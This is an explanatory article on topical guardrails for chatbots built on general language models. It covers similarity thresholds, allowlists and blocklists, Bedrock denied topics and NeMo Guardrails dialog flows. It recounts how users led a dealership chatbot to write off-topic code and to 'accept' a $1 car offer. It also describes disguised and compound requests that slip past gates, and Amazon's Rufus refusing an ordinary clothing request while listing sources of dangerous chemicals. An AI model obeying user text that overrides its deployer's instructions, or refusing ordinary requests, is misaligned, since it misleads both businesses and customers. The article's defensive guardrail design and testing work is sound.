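# Topical Rails and Semantic Similarity Gates: Keeping a General Language Model to Permitted Topics

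## What a topical gate does and where it sits

A large language model is a program that replies to text with text, and the big commercial ones can do so on almost any subject. Companies rent these models and build narrow products on them, such as a help desk for a shop or a booking assistant for an airline. A topical gate is a separate layer, outside the model, that checks whether a message falls within the product's permitted topics and rejects it if it does not.

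A topical gate is one kind of guardrail. In *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input, output or both and determines whether and how to intervene. Most guardrail work concerns harm, such as hate speech or leaked personal data. A topical gate also screens for harmless requests, such as one for a sonnet, that fall outside what the company set out to offer. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) calls a prompt off-topic when it is "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt". The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the product's builder writes and the model receives before every conversation. Users usually don't see it.

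### The Chevrolet chatbot

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, found that its chatbot would do more than discuss cars. The bot ran on ChatGPT and came from Fullpath, which sells marketing and sales software to dealers. VentureBeat reported that one visitor, Chris White, asked for a Python script to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and got it. Another, Chris Bakke, told the bot to end every answer by calling it a legally binding offer, then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe with a starting price of $58,195, and the bot accepted.

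White's script is a better example of a topical failure than Bakke's more famous one-dollar offer. A Chevrolet dealer wants its bot to discuss the price of a Tahoe, so even a flawless topical gate would probably have let the offer through. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* also describes a long exchange in which the bot appeared to recommend a Ford pickup. That was embarrassing for the dealer, but the gate would probably have passed it too because it was on topic.

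Most of the evidence is screenshots that visitors posted. When The Autopian tried Fullpath's bots on other dealers' sites about a day later, it got only refusals. Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar* offers firmer evidence, since its reporter tested the bot of another dealership, Quirk Chevrolet in Massachusetts. After a little prodding, the bot chatted about Harry Potter, espionage and the film *Three Days of the Condor*, and it wrote a poem about Chevrolet before the site suspended the reporter's access.

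Fullpath, which sold the chatbot, disputed the scale of the problem using its own figures. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, its chief executive, Horwitz (2023), counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and claimed that 99% failed, which would leave about 30 that worked. A company statement in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* claims that the bot thwarted every one of more than 3,000 attempts to "hack" it. Perhaps Fullpath defined an attempt differently in each count.

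Horwitz also argued that real shoppers don't behave like this, which is mostly true. But a month later, Fortune (2024) reported that a customer of the parcel firm DPD, unable to reach a human representative through the firm's chatbot, asked the bot for a joke and a poem. The bot told a joke and wrote a poem about its own uselessness.

The Chevrolet bot could write Python because it was still a general model. By The Autopian's account, Fullpath reportedly tuned ChatGPT for car sales and linked it to dealers' own systems. Work of that kind teaches a model about cars without removing what it already knows about fluid dynamics. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes the general weakness: a user's wording can override the builder's hidden instructions, and the general model underneath then answers as it would anywhere else. White's request, as VentureBeat quoted it, contained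 no trick at all. (Some later stories of this type look false. In 2026 viral posts claimed that McDonald's support bot would debug code, but a source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of it, and Chipotle dismissed a similar post about its own bot as a Photoshop job.)

Outsiders also cannot easily tell who should have set the limits. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 622* lists General Motors among the bot's deployers, but GM told The Autopian that individual dealers sign up for the tool themselves. Fullpath advertised a setup that took dealers "zero effort".

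### A bank assistant and five messages

Suppose a retail bank puts an assistant in its app to help customers with their accounts: balances, cards, payments and fees. Other channels handle the bank's other business, including loans. Five messages illustrate most of the cases the assistant will encounter.

- "I've lost my card." This is in scope, and the customer is in a hurry.
- "Write me a poem about autumn." Off-topic and harmless.
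- "Which mortgage should I take?" This one is near-scope. The bank sells mortgages, but an account assistant probably shouldn't recommend one. Somebody at the bank has to decide that before anyone can say whether the gate got it right.
- "Block my card and draft my history essay." A compound request, half of it urgent and half of it none of the bank's business.
- An off-topic task presented as bank work. This is a disguised request: it borrows the bank's vocabulary, but the work it asks for has nothing to do with the customer's account.

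### From message to reply

When a customer types the poem request, the app sends it to the bank's server, where software can inspect it before anything else happens. If a gate blocks the request at this point, the general model never receives it and the bank pays nothing for an answer.

If the message passes, the server sends it to the model along with the system prompt and the earlier turns of the conversation. At this stage the control is the system prompt, where the bank can write that the assistant discusses accounts and declines everything else. The model's reply returns through the server, and software can check it too before the customer reads it.

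The check ahead of the model can use only the request. The check on the reply helps catch the disguised message, because the reply contains what the customer actually wanted, however bank-like the request sounded. But by then the bank has already paid to generate the reply, and it must hold the text back until the check finishes.

In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe an NVIDIA toolkit that works as a proxy of this kind between user and model and steers conversations through scripted dialog flows. They tested checks on the model's input and output using a balanced set of harmful and helpful requests. With OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the system blocked 93% of harmful requests without the added checks. With both checks it blocked close to 99%, along with 2% of the helpful requests. Using both was much more robust than using either alone. It is unclear how far these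 results carry over to topics, because the 93% presumably reflects the model's own safety training, and general models have no comparable training to refuse harmless off-topic requests, such as one for a poem about autumn.

### Limits inside the model and outside it

With a system prompt, the model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's message together as text, and the same generation process determines both whether it answers and what it says. A gate moves the first decision to a separate component. The bank can test or replace this component and log its verdicts without changing the model, and once the gate has refused a message, the model's own tendencies no longer matter.

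Training is the other way to put a limit inside the model. Dong and colleagues distinguish methods that change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from methods that engineer its inputs and outputs. They note that retraining is expensive and often impossible with a closed model. Rebedea and colleagues similarly distinguish "embedded" rails, which training puts into the model and users can't easily change afterwards, from "programmable" rails, which a developer defines at runtime. Both papers group prompt engineering with the outside methods, which fairly describes the work involved. For someone assessing a product, though, the prompt belongs with training, because in both cases the model itself has to refuse.

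*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models stay on topic when instructed to. It uses 1,080 synthetic conversations across nine domains, with inserted "distractors", user turns that lead away from the assigned task. For instance, after a bot has booked a flight, the user asks how to get a pilot's license. The system prompt told each model to answer anything irrelevant with a fixed apology. On the banking conversations, which were reserved for testing, GPT-4-Turbo deflected 74% of the distractors and Mixtral-Instruct, an open model, deflected 47%. An in-house NVIDIA model deflected 23% before it was trained on such dialogues and 99% afterward.

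Those percentages are rough. Sreedhar and colleagues detected refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I am sorry", so a model that steered the user back in other words could be counted as having gone off topic. However, the distractors were simplistic, as they acknowledge, and every general-purpose model did markedly worse on a small set that human experts wrote. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones probably follow such instructions better. The experiment still shows that an instruction to stay on topic can fail often, and that a company able to train its model can prevent many of these failures.

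A gate should not replace the limits built into the model. Rebedea and colleagues advise against using their toolkit alone when that can be avoided, especially for safety, although they consider it workable without extra mechanisms for task-oriented assistants.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and thresholds

A gate must recognize that "my Visa has gone missing" belongs with "I've lost my card", though the two sentences share only the word "my". One way is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A good embedding model gives texts with similar meanings lists that are close together. NeMo Guardrails, as Dong and colleagues describe it, embeds each incoming message with a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and then looks up the nearest stored examples.

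The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ with $n$ numbers each,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction affects the result. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in almost the same direction, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0, which means they are perpendicular. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

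A semantic similarity gate stores the embeddings of example requests, $e_1, \dots, e_k$. It embeds the new message as $m$, compares it with each example and keeps the best score:

$$s(m) = \max_{j} \cos(m, e_j)$$

If the examples are permitted requests, the gate accepts the message when $s(m) \ge t$, where $t$ is the threshold, and refuses it otherwise. Suppose the lost card scores 0.85 against the bank's examples, the mortgage question 0.55 and the poem 0.10 (invented figures). Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 handles the card and the poem correctly. The mortgage question passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.6, so the bank has to decide whether to permit it.

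Similarity thresholds don't transfer well from one task to another. Sreedhar and colleagues flagged near-duplicate scenarios in their dataset using a MiniLM cosine score of 0.9, chosen by inspecting the pairs it caught. That threshold is sensible for near-duplicates, but a bank that used it for its topical gate would probably turn away many customers who describe a lost card in their own words. Builders therefore calibrate the threshold on messages from their own product.

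### Counting the errors

A gate can err by refusing an in-scope request (a false refusal) or by letting an off-topic one through (a miss). Fast Company describes an exchange in which Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus made both errors, refusing to help a customer find a basic item of clothing and then listing places to get dangerous chemicals.

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 messages through its gate after staff have labelled each one by hand. The counts here are invented.

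| | Gate refuses | Gate accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| In scope | 27 (false refusals) | 873 | 900 |

Precision, the share of refusals that were correct, is 75% (80 of 107). Recall, the share of off-topic messages that the gate refused, is 80% (80 of 100). Overall accuracy is 95%, which overstates how well the gate works, because a gate that refused nothing would still be 90% accurate.

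Both definitions treat off-topic messages as the target, as does *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. If in-scope messages are the target instead, the same gate has 98% precision (873 of 893) and 97% recall (873 of 900). Both conventions are valid, so an assessor who reads "97% recall" needs to know which class was the target. Sreedhar and colleagues report recall for both classes, and GPT-4-Turbo's is 74% on distractors and 98.5% on ordinary banking turns. Fullpath's 99%, if accurate, is recall on unwanted requests, and a bot that refused everybody would score 100% on that measure. Horwitz gives no matching count of shoppers whom the bot wrongly turned away.

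Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is off-topic. In the test above, one message in ten is off-topic, but the share is probably far lower for a real bank. If 100 messages in 10,000 are off-topic and the gate's error rates stay the same, it still catches 80 of them but also refuses 297 in-scope messages. Precision drops to 21%, so nearly four in five refusals go to customers asking about their accounts.

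A compound message such as "Block my card and draft my history essay" doesn't fit in any one cell of the table. If the gate refuses the whole message, a lost card stays active, but if it accepts the whole message, the model may write the essay as well as block the card. The bank's testers therefore have to score the two halves separately.

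## Choosing between a list of permitted topics and a list of forbidden ones

Before building a gate, the bank has to choose between an allowlist and a blocklist. An allowlist contains permitted requests, and the gate blocks any message that doesn't resemble one of them. A blocklist contains forbidden requests, and the gate blocks only messages that resemble one of those.

### One measurement, two rules

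Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be the embeddings of permitted examples and $f_1, \dots, f_l$ the embeddings of forbidden ones. Scoring a message $m$ against each list as before gives

$$s_P(m) = \max_j \cos(m, p_j), \qquad s_F(m) = \max_j \cos(m, f_j)$$

An allowlist gate refuses $m$ when $s_P(m)$ is below the threshold $t_P$, and a blocklist gate refuses $m$ when $s_F(m)$ is at or above the threshold $t_F$.

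Allowlists and blocklists use the same similarity measurement. Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* describes a product that switches between them with a single setting. The value "contains_any" makes the builder's list an allowlist, and "contains_none" makes it a blocklist. The default is a third option, "contains_all", which requires a message to resemble every entry at once. A bank that entered its permitted topics and kept the default would probably refuse nearly every customer.

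The two rules differ in how they handle a message that resembles nothing on the list. For example, a request for a poem about autumn scores low against almost any list a bank would write. An allowlist gate refuses the request because of that low score, while a blocklist gate accepts it.

Each gate keeps only the highest score, so adding an example can raise a message's score but never lower it. A new permitted example can only turn refusals into acceptances, and a new forbidden example can only turn acceptances into refusals. Raising the permitted threshold $t_P$ increases refusals, while raising the forbidden threshold $t_F$ reduces them.

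### The bank's messages under each rule

Suppose the bank's permitted examples cover lost cards, balances, payments and fees, and its forbidden examples cover mortgage recommendations, investment advice and cryptocurrency. Both thresholds are 0.6. The scores below are invented. The sixth message, which is new, is a harmful request on a permitted topic.

| Message | $s_P$ | Allowlist | $s_F$ | Blocklist |
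|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've lost my card." | 0.85 | accepts | 0.15 | accepts |
| "Write me a poem about autumn." | 0.10 | refuses | 0.05 | accepts |
| "Which mortgage should I take?" | 0.55 | refuses | 0.85 | refuses |
| "Block my card and draft my history essay." | 0.65 | accepts | 0.10 | accepts |
| An off-topic task presented as bank work | 0.70 | accepts | 0.20 | accepts |
| "How do I move money out of my father's account without him noticing?" | 0.75 | accepts | 0.30 | accepts |

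The rules disagree only about the poem. Nobody at the bank thought to forbid poetry, so the blocklist gate lets it through.

Both gates refuse the mortgage question, but the allowlist gate does so only by a small margin, because mortgages are close in meaning to the permitted topics of payments and fees. The blocklist gate refuses it by a wide margin, but only because someone included mortgages in the list of forbidden topics.

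The compound message passes both gates because one embedding represents the whole message, and the half about the card pulls that embedding toward the permitted examples. The disguised task passes because its banking vocabulary has much the same effect.

The question about the father's account passes the allowlist because the gate measures subject matter, and moving money between accounts is a subject the assistant is meant to discuss. A threshold high enough to refuse this message would also refuse many honest questions about payments.

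### Denied topics in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers language models, lets customers add a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. The topical filter, called denied topics, is a blocklist. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies.

For each topic, the builder writes a name and a definition, and can add up to five sample phrases of at most 100 characters each, such as "Should I invest in gold?" One guardrail holds up to 30 topics. It checks the user's prompts and the model's replies against every topic, and on a match it returns a message the builder wrote in advance. The builder can also have the guardrail report matches without blocking anything, which helps when testing on live traffic.

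A definition can be up to 200 characters long in the older Classic tier and 1,000 in the Standard tier, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, though other AWS pages still give 200 without distinguishing the two. Classic covers English, French and Spanish. Standard, introduced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better.

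Denied topics have no threshold for the builder to set, unlike a semantic similarity gate. If a topic catches too many messages, the builder has to reword its definition or change the sample phrases.

A builder also can't turn the feature into an allowlist, because DENY is the only valid value that AWS's *GuardrailTopicConfig* lists for a topic's "type" field. AWS tells builders not to write negative definitions such as "All contents except medical information", so the bank can't define a topic as everything other than bank accounts. To block the poem, it would have to use one of its 30 topics on poetry. It would need others for homework, programming and recipes, and 30 topics can't cover every unrelated subject its customers might raise.

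AWS's rule against exceptions also affects near-scope requests. Its sample definition of investment advice includes guidance on managing funds with the aim of "achieving specific financial objectives". If a customer saving for a house asks which of the bank's savings accounts would suit her, her question seems to meet that definition, although an account assistant should probably answer it. Because the bank may not add "except savings accounts", it would have to define the topic more narrowly from the start, perhaps as recommendations to buy, sell or hold shares, bonds and funds.

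### Gateways that take both kinds of example

An AI gateway is software that a company runs between its applications and the models they use, so that one set of rules covers all the traffic. Several gateways accept both permitted and forbidden examples from a builder and use embeddings to compare messages with each set.

WSO2, which sells software for managing connections between programs, describes one such filter in *Semantic Prompt Guard*. The filter takes a list of allowed phrases and a list of denied ones, each with its own cosine similarity threshold, which defaults to 0.65. For a coding assistant, WSO2 suggests a threshold of 0.60 and four allowed phrases, including "write code" and "debug this function".

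AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, has no default similarity thresholds and rejects a list submitted without one, because scores vary between embedding models, according to API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*. API7's example allowlist for a shop's support assistant has three phrases, about refunds, late packages and changed addresses, with a threshold of 0.3. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports that, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, support requests scored from 0.309 to 0.574 against that list and off-topic requests scored 0.180 or less.

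WSO2's default of 0.65 looks high against those figures. WSO2's sample configuration uses the same embedding model, and at that threshold API7's allowlist would have refused every support request API7 measured. Other examples would produce different scores, and WSO2 tells builders to adjust the default as they observe results. But a bank that switched on an allowlist and kept the default might turn away most of its customers.

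WSO2's guidance on adjusting the thresholds can also mislead, because it calls a higher threshold "stricter" for both lists. A higher threshold requires a closer match on either list, but on the denied phrases it blocks fewer messages, which makes the gate more lenient. API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* notes that raising a threshold affects the two lists differently.

AISIX also checks messages one at a time, by default up to the user's eight most recent. If any message resembles none of the permitted examples, the gateway rejects the whole request. A customer who types "ok, thanks" after one answer and then asks about a late package could have the request rejected because of the earlier message. API7 recommends including such short remarks when setting the threshold. A builder can also restrict the check to the latest turn.

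The choice between lists also arises outside similarity gates. *Restrict to Topic Guardrail*, from the web-publishing system Drupal, describes a filter in which a language model compares each message with written lists of allowed or disallowed topics.

### What each list leaves out

Any list will be incomplete, and the effect of a gap depends on the kind of list. Suppose a bank's customer writes, "My mother has died. What do I do about her account?" If none of the permitted examples mentions bereavement, an allowlist gate may refuse the customer at a very bad moment, while a blocklist gate would let the question through because bereavement isn't a forbidden topic.

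Chris White got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to write Python code for the Navier-Stokes equations. No car dealer writing a blocklist would have thought to include those equations, but an allowlist of questions about cars, prices and servicing would very probably have refused the request without anyone having foreseen it. It would very probably also refuse harmful requests far from the product's subject, such as instructions for making a weapon.

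Gaps in an allowlist are also easier to find than gaps in a blocklist. Every false refusal is in the gate's record of refusals, where staff can read through a few hundred and add the missing examples. A blocklist gate's misses are scattered among thousands of ordinary accepted messages, and a customer who asked for a poem and got one is unlikely to report it.

Whoever writes a blocklist has to anticipate wording as well as subjects. In September 2026 API7 tested five embedding models on 250 messages, using short lists of forbidden examples covering weapons, illegal drugs, leaks of personal data, mentions of competitors and attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. For English messages, it set each model's threshold so that the gate refused at most 5% of ordinary ones. Every model caught all the close paraphrases of forbidden examples. Among messages with the same goal but unrelated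 wording, four models caught between 13% and 40%, and Google's gemini-embedding-001 caught 73%. Each of those percentages is rough because it comes from only 15 messages. But API7 has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a method it sells.

An allowlist also depends on wording, so it can reject legitimate questions from customers. In API7's support example, a question about the status of an order scored 0.309, just above the threshold of 0.3, and a slightly odder phrasing might have fallen below it.

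Which list costs less depends on how much of the traffic is off-topic. Let $q$ be that share. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the shares of off-topic messages that the allowlist and the blocklist miss, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the shares of in-scope messages that they wrongly refuse. If each miss costs the company $c_u$ and each false refusal costs it $c_r$, the allowlist is cheaper when

$$q\,(u_B - u_A)\,c_u > (1-q)\,(r_A - r_B)\,c_r$$

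Suppose the allowlist misses 20% of off-topic messages and wrongly refuses 3% of in-scope ones, like the gate in the earlier table of errors, while the blocklist misses 70% and wrongly refuses 0.5%. If 1% of traffic is off-topic, the allowlist is better only when a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a false refusal. For a bank, writing a stray poem surely does less harm than stopping a customer from reporting a lost card. If 10% of traffic is off-topic, the allowlist is better even when a miss does half as much harm as a false refusal. The off-topic share can rise quickly, as Fullpath found after the Chevrolet screenshots spread.

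### Using both lists

A gate with both lists accepts a message only when

$$s_F(m) < t_F \quad \text{and} \quad s_P(m) \ge t_P$$

Kong's gateway rejects a message that matches a forbidden example, even if it also matches a permitted one, and rejects a message that matches neither list. AISIX applies the same rule and checks the forbidden list first. The order doesn't affect which messages pass, because a message has to pass both tests, but it can affect the records, since AISIX may stop at the forbidden list without scoring the message against the permitted one.

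The main benefit of using both lists is that the blocklist can catch requests just outside the permitted topics, so the bank can lower the allowlist's threshold. With $t_P$ at 0.3 in the bank's table, the allowlist still refuses the poem, which scores 0.10, and is much less likely to refuse oddly worded questions from customers. The mortgage question now passes the allowlist at 0.55, but the blocklist catches it at 0.85. The blocklist only needs to cover the few neighboring subjects that the bank can name in advance, because the allowlist keeps out the unlimited range of unrelated ones.

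A gate that uses both lists needs two thresholds, which not every product provides. The "hybrid" mode of *Semantic Prompt Guardrail* in WSO2's API Manager, for example, applies one threshold to both lists. API7's examples use 0.3 for permitted phrases and 0.47 for forbidden ones, with the same embedding model. At a shared threshold of 0.47, API7's support assistant would refuse the questions about order status, returns and cancellations, which scored 0.309, 0.427 and 0.452. At a shared 0.3, the gate would refuse some ordinary requests on subjects related to API7's forbidden lists, because such requests scored as high as 0.498 with that model.

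A blocklist meant to catch harmful requests on permitted topics can also block legitimate ones. If the bank added "move money out of someone's account without them noticing" to its forbidden examples, the gate would probably also refuse a fraud victim who urgently needs help and writes, "Someone moved money out of my account without me noticing." The two sentences share nearly all their words and describe the same event, so their embeddings are probably very close.

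API7's measurements suggest that this problem is common. With four of the five embedding models, between 44% and 57% of the forbidden attempts scored no higher than the highest-scoring ordinary request on a related subject. With gemini-embedding-001, the figure was 12%. A threshold low enough to catch any of these attempts would also refuse at least one legitimate request.

Kong's *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic* gives example lists for a workplace IT assistant. They permit cybersecurity best practices and incident response but forbid instructions on exploiting vulnerabilities or writing malware. A question from an employee who wants to understand the malware on her laptop could be close to both lists. The forbidden list also includes "Content unrelated to work, such as entertainment or dating". The embedding of that phrase is probably near messages about films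 and relationships but far from other off-topic requests, such as help with fluid dynamics. The allowlist already blocks off-topic messages, so the entry adds little.

A separate filter is a better way to catch harmful text than a topic list. Bedrock Guardrails runs content filters for harmful text alongside its denied topics, and Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to sort messages into categories of harm. Some classifiers trained to detect off-topic prompts also catch some harmful ones.

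### Writing the scope statement

None of these tools can determine whether the bank's assistant should discuss mortgages. Dong and colleagues argue that establishing a guardrail's requirements is often the hard part of building it, and that each application needs precise requirements and ways to measure them. They recommend involving people from several disciplines, which at a bank would probably mean support staff, who know what customers ask, and compliance staff, who know what the bank may not say.

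The requirements for a topical gate can fit in a scope statement of a page or two that lists what the assistant handles and what it declines. The near-scope cases are the most useful part. There seems to be little research on how to write a scope statement, but AWS's advice on denied topics is a useful start, even for a company that never uses Bedrock. AWS recommends describing a theme clearly, leaving out instructions such as "block", and not defining a topic by the words or names that appear in it.

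The last point matters most for near-scope requests, because the same word can appear in a message the model should answer and in one it should refuse. Part of the bank's statement might look like this.

| Message | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Which mortgage should I take?" | Decline and refer to the mortgage team | Recommending a loan is advice |
| "When does my mortgage payment leave my account?" | Answer | It concerns a payment from the account |
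| "Which of your savings accounts pays the most interest?" | Answer | The customer wants a fact about an account |
| "Should I put my savings into shares?" | Decline and refer to an adviser | Investment advice |
| "My mother has died. What do I do about her account?" | Answer briefly and offer a person | In scope, and too sensitive to refuse |
| "ok, thanks" | Accept | Ordinary conversation |
| "How do I move money out of my father's account without him noticing?" | In scope by topic; the harm filter should refuse | A topical gate would probably accept it |

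The statement should give a reason for each decision, because the examples can't cover every case. Someone who has read that recommending a loan counts as advice can work out what to do with a question about car finance. The statement should also specify how to handle messages that mix permitted and forbidden requests. The bank presumably wants the assistant to block the card and decline the essay when a customer asks for both. If a gate can only accept or refuse whole messages, the bank ought to find that out before buying it.

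An easy way to test the statement is to have two staff members separately label the same 100 real or realistic messages as permitted or not, using the statement as their only guide. Where they disagree, the statement is probably unclear, and no threshold will fix that. The bank can then rewrite the unclear lines and repeat the test with new messages.

Some of the messages labeled as permitted can become allowlist examples, and some of the declined near-scope ones can become blocklist examples or guide the wording of denied topics. The bank should hold back the rest to count the gate's false refusals and misses. A message that is also on the list scores about 1.0 against itself, so testing with it doesn't show how the gate treats a customer who words things differently.

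## Restricting a conversation with NeMo Guardrails dialog flows

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit uses short scripts called dialog flows, each of which pairs a kind of customer message with what the assistant should do next. NVIDIA uses the term "topical rail" for a flow that steers or limits the topic of a conversation. Once the bank has written its scope statement, it can use a set of these rails as a topical gate.

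The design borrows from older chatbots, whose builders drew up a closed list of intents (things a customer might want) and trained software to sort each message into one of them. The replies also came from a closed list. Rebedea and colleagues say this approach gives tight control but is rigid and laborious to maintain. Their toolkit keeps the scripts and uses a language model to interpret messages and fill in whatever the scripts don't cover. This makes the assistant more flexible, but it also means that a bank's assistant can still answer off-topic requests, such as writing a poem, if no flow covers them.

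### How the runtime handles a message

The toolkit's runtime processes each message. To prepare it, the bank writes canonical forms, which are short phrases for what a message means, such as "ask about card fees", and lists a few example messages under each one. The runtime embeds those examples and stores them for searching.

When a customer writes something, the runtime embeds the message and finds the five most similar stored examples. According to NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*, the search applies no minimum score by default. It therefore returns examples even when none is related to the message.

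The runtime then puts the examples into a prompt and asks the language model to write a canonical form for the new message. The prompt that Rebedea and colleagues print has four parts: general instructions about the assistant, a sample conversation, the five examples with their canonical forms, and the current conversation, which ends with the customer's latest message. The model continues the pattern by writing that message's canonical form underneath. For this step, they set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero.

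The similarity search only picks the examples that go into the prompt. The model then writes the label, which doesn't have to be a predefined one. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* compares canonical forms to the intents of older chatbots, except that the bot "is not constrained to use only the pre-defined list".

Next the runtime looks for a flow that continues from that canonical form. If it finds one, the flow supplies the next step, either a message from the assistant or an action. An action is the company's own code, such as a function that blocks a card. If there is no such flow, the runtime retrieves the five most relevant flows, adds them to a second prompt, and has the model predict the next step. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes both paths, and most problems for a topical gate arise when the model has to predict the step.

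The last stage produces the reply. If the bank has written a text for the chosen step, the runtime sends it unchanged, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains. Otherwise, the runtime looks up similar sample replies, adds relevant passages from any documents the bank has supplied, and has the model write the reply. It then checks whether another step follows, so a single message can trigger an action and then an answer.

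### A short configuration

The flows are written in Colang, which mixes English phrases with a Python-like layout. NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* recommends indenting by two spaces. A first version for the bank might look like this.

```text
define user report lost card
  "I've lost my card."
  "Someone has stolen my debit card."
  "I can't find my bank card."

define user ask about card fees
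  "What does a replacement card cost?"
  "Is there a fee for using my card abroad?"
  "Why did you charge me a card fee?"

define user ask for mortgage recommendation
  "Should I get a fixed or a variable mortgage?"
  "Which of your home loans is best for me?"
  "What mortgage do you recommend?"

define bot explain how to block card
  "Open Cards in the app and choose Block card."

define bot refer to mortgage team
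  "I can't recommend a mortgage, but our mortgage team can help."

define flow lost card
  user report lost card
  bot explain how to block card

define flow card fees
  user ask about card fees
  bot explain card fees

define flow mortgage recommendation
  user ask for mortgage recommendation
  bot refer to mortgage team
```

The "define user" blocks hold example messages, the "define bot" blocks hold fixed replies, and the flows connect them. The bank has written no fixed reply for "explain card fees", so the model writes that answer itself, preferably from the bank's fee schedule. The mortgage flow implements one line of the scope statement.

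The bank doesn't have to register these flows anywhere else. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, any flow that isn't a check on the customer's input, the model's output or retrieved documents automatically becomes a dialog or execution rail.

If a customer types "My Visa has gone missing," the search probably returns the three lost-card examples and a couple of others. With those in its prompt, the model writes only "report lost card", which the customer doesn't see. The lost card flow starts with exactly that phrase, so the next step is "explain how to block card", and the runtime sends the bank's fixed text.

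Suppose the customer types "Write me a poem about autumn." The search returns five banking examples, because the bank has stored nothing else. None of them fits, so the model probably writes its own label, such as "ask for poem". No flow starts with that label, so the runtime gives the model the bank's three flows as examples and prompts it for the next step. The model may well produce something like "write poem", and in a third call it writes the poem.

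The model may also decline, since the prompt includes the mortgage flow as an example of a polite refusal and the bank's general instructions can tell the model to stick to accounts. But the refusal then depends on the model obeying the kind of instruction that general-purpose models often failed to follow in the *CantTalkAboutThis* tests.

### Why flows alone are not an allowlist

The toolkit is working as intended when it lets the poem through. Rebedea and colleagues wanted the model to generalize from a few flows to requests that nobody had scripted. In their example, a travel assistant has a flow for booking bus tickets. If a customer wants a flight instead, the model should come up with a similar flow for flights, which could save the travel company a lot of work. NVIDIA's introduction to the toolkit calls this step "match or generate".

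NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* includes an example in which no flow matches the user's message. A user asks how many people were unemployed in March, and the model labels the question "ask about headline numbers". The log shows that the runtime then calls an action named `generate_next_step`, which prompts the model to choose the next step, and the assistant gives the figure. That answer is unobjectionable, but the runtime handles the request for a poem in the same way.

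Anyone assessing a finished product can ask the assistant for a poem and search the event log for `generate_next_step`. If that action appears, no flow covered the request and the model generated the next step itself, even if the reply was a refusal.

A message that matches none of the flows for permitted topics still goes to the model, so those flows don't make an allowlist. Flows that refuse particular subjects make a blocklist, and messages on any other subject also go to the model.

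NVIDIA's tutorial builds a blocklist, although its stated aim sounds like an allowlist. Its example assistant answers employees' questions about a fictional company's handbook. NVIDIA's *Demo Use Case* states the goal for off-topic questions: "Guarantee that the bot only responds to specific topics." The lesson *Topical Rails* adds flows that refuse particular subjects, including criminal activity, and the finished example keeps the rails against unwanted topics in a file called `disallow.co`. A builder who copied this pattern would have rules about crime but none about other off-topic subjects, such as sonnets or the Navier-Stokes equations.

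### Adding a catch-all refusal

The remedy depends on flow priorities. The runtime passes an unmatched message to the model through a built-in flow, which NVIDIA publishes. That flow starts with `user ...`, which matches any customer message, and has a priority of 0.9. Other flows have a priority of 1 unless the builder sets a different one. When two flows both offer a next step, the runtime takes the one with the higher priority, so it always chooses the bank's lost card flow over the built-in flow.

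A catch-all refusal has to lose to the bank's own flows and beat the built-in one. Its priority therefore belongs between 0.9 and 1.

```text
define bot decline other requests
  "I can only help with accounts, cards, payments and fees."

define flow decline everything else
  priority 0.95
  user ...
  bot decline other requests
```

With this flow in place, the model still labels the poem request, and no specific flow handles that label. But the catch-all now supplies the next step before the built-in flow can ask the model for one, so the customer receives the fixed refusal. At a priority of 0.8, the catch-all would never run. At 1, it would tie with the bank's other flows, and the right flow might not reliably win when, for example, a customer reports a lost card.

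This flow is inferred from the priorities that NVIDIA documents, and NVIDIA does not supply it. The bank should therefore test it on the version of NeMo Guardrails it installs by sending a poem request and a lost-card message and checking the event log for each. Builders can also override the built-in flows, so the bank could instead replace the one that calls the model, but the separate catch-all is easier to find and to switch off during testing.

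With the catch-all on, the assistant refuses every message that no other flow covers. With only the three flows above, it would refuse "hello", "ok, thanks", a question about a balance, and "My mother has died. What do I do about her account?" The bank needs a flow for each "answer" or "accept" row in its scope statement, plus some for ordinary conversation, before it enables the catch-all for customers.

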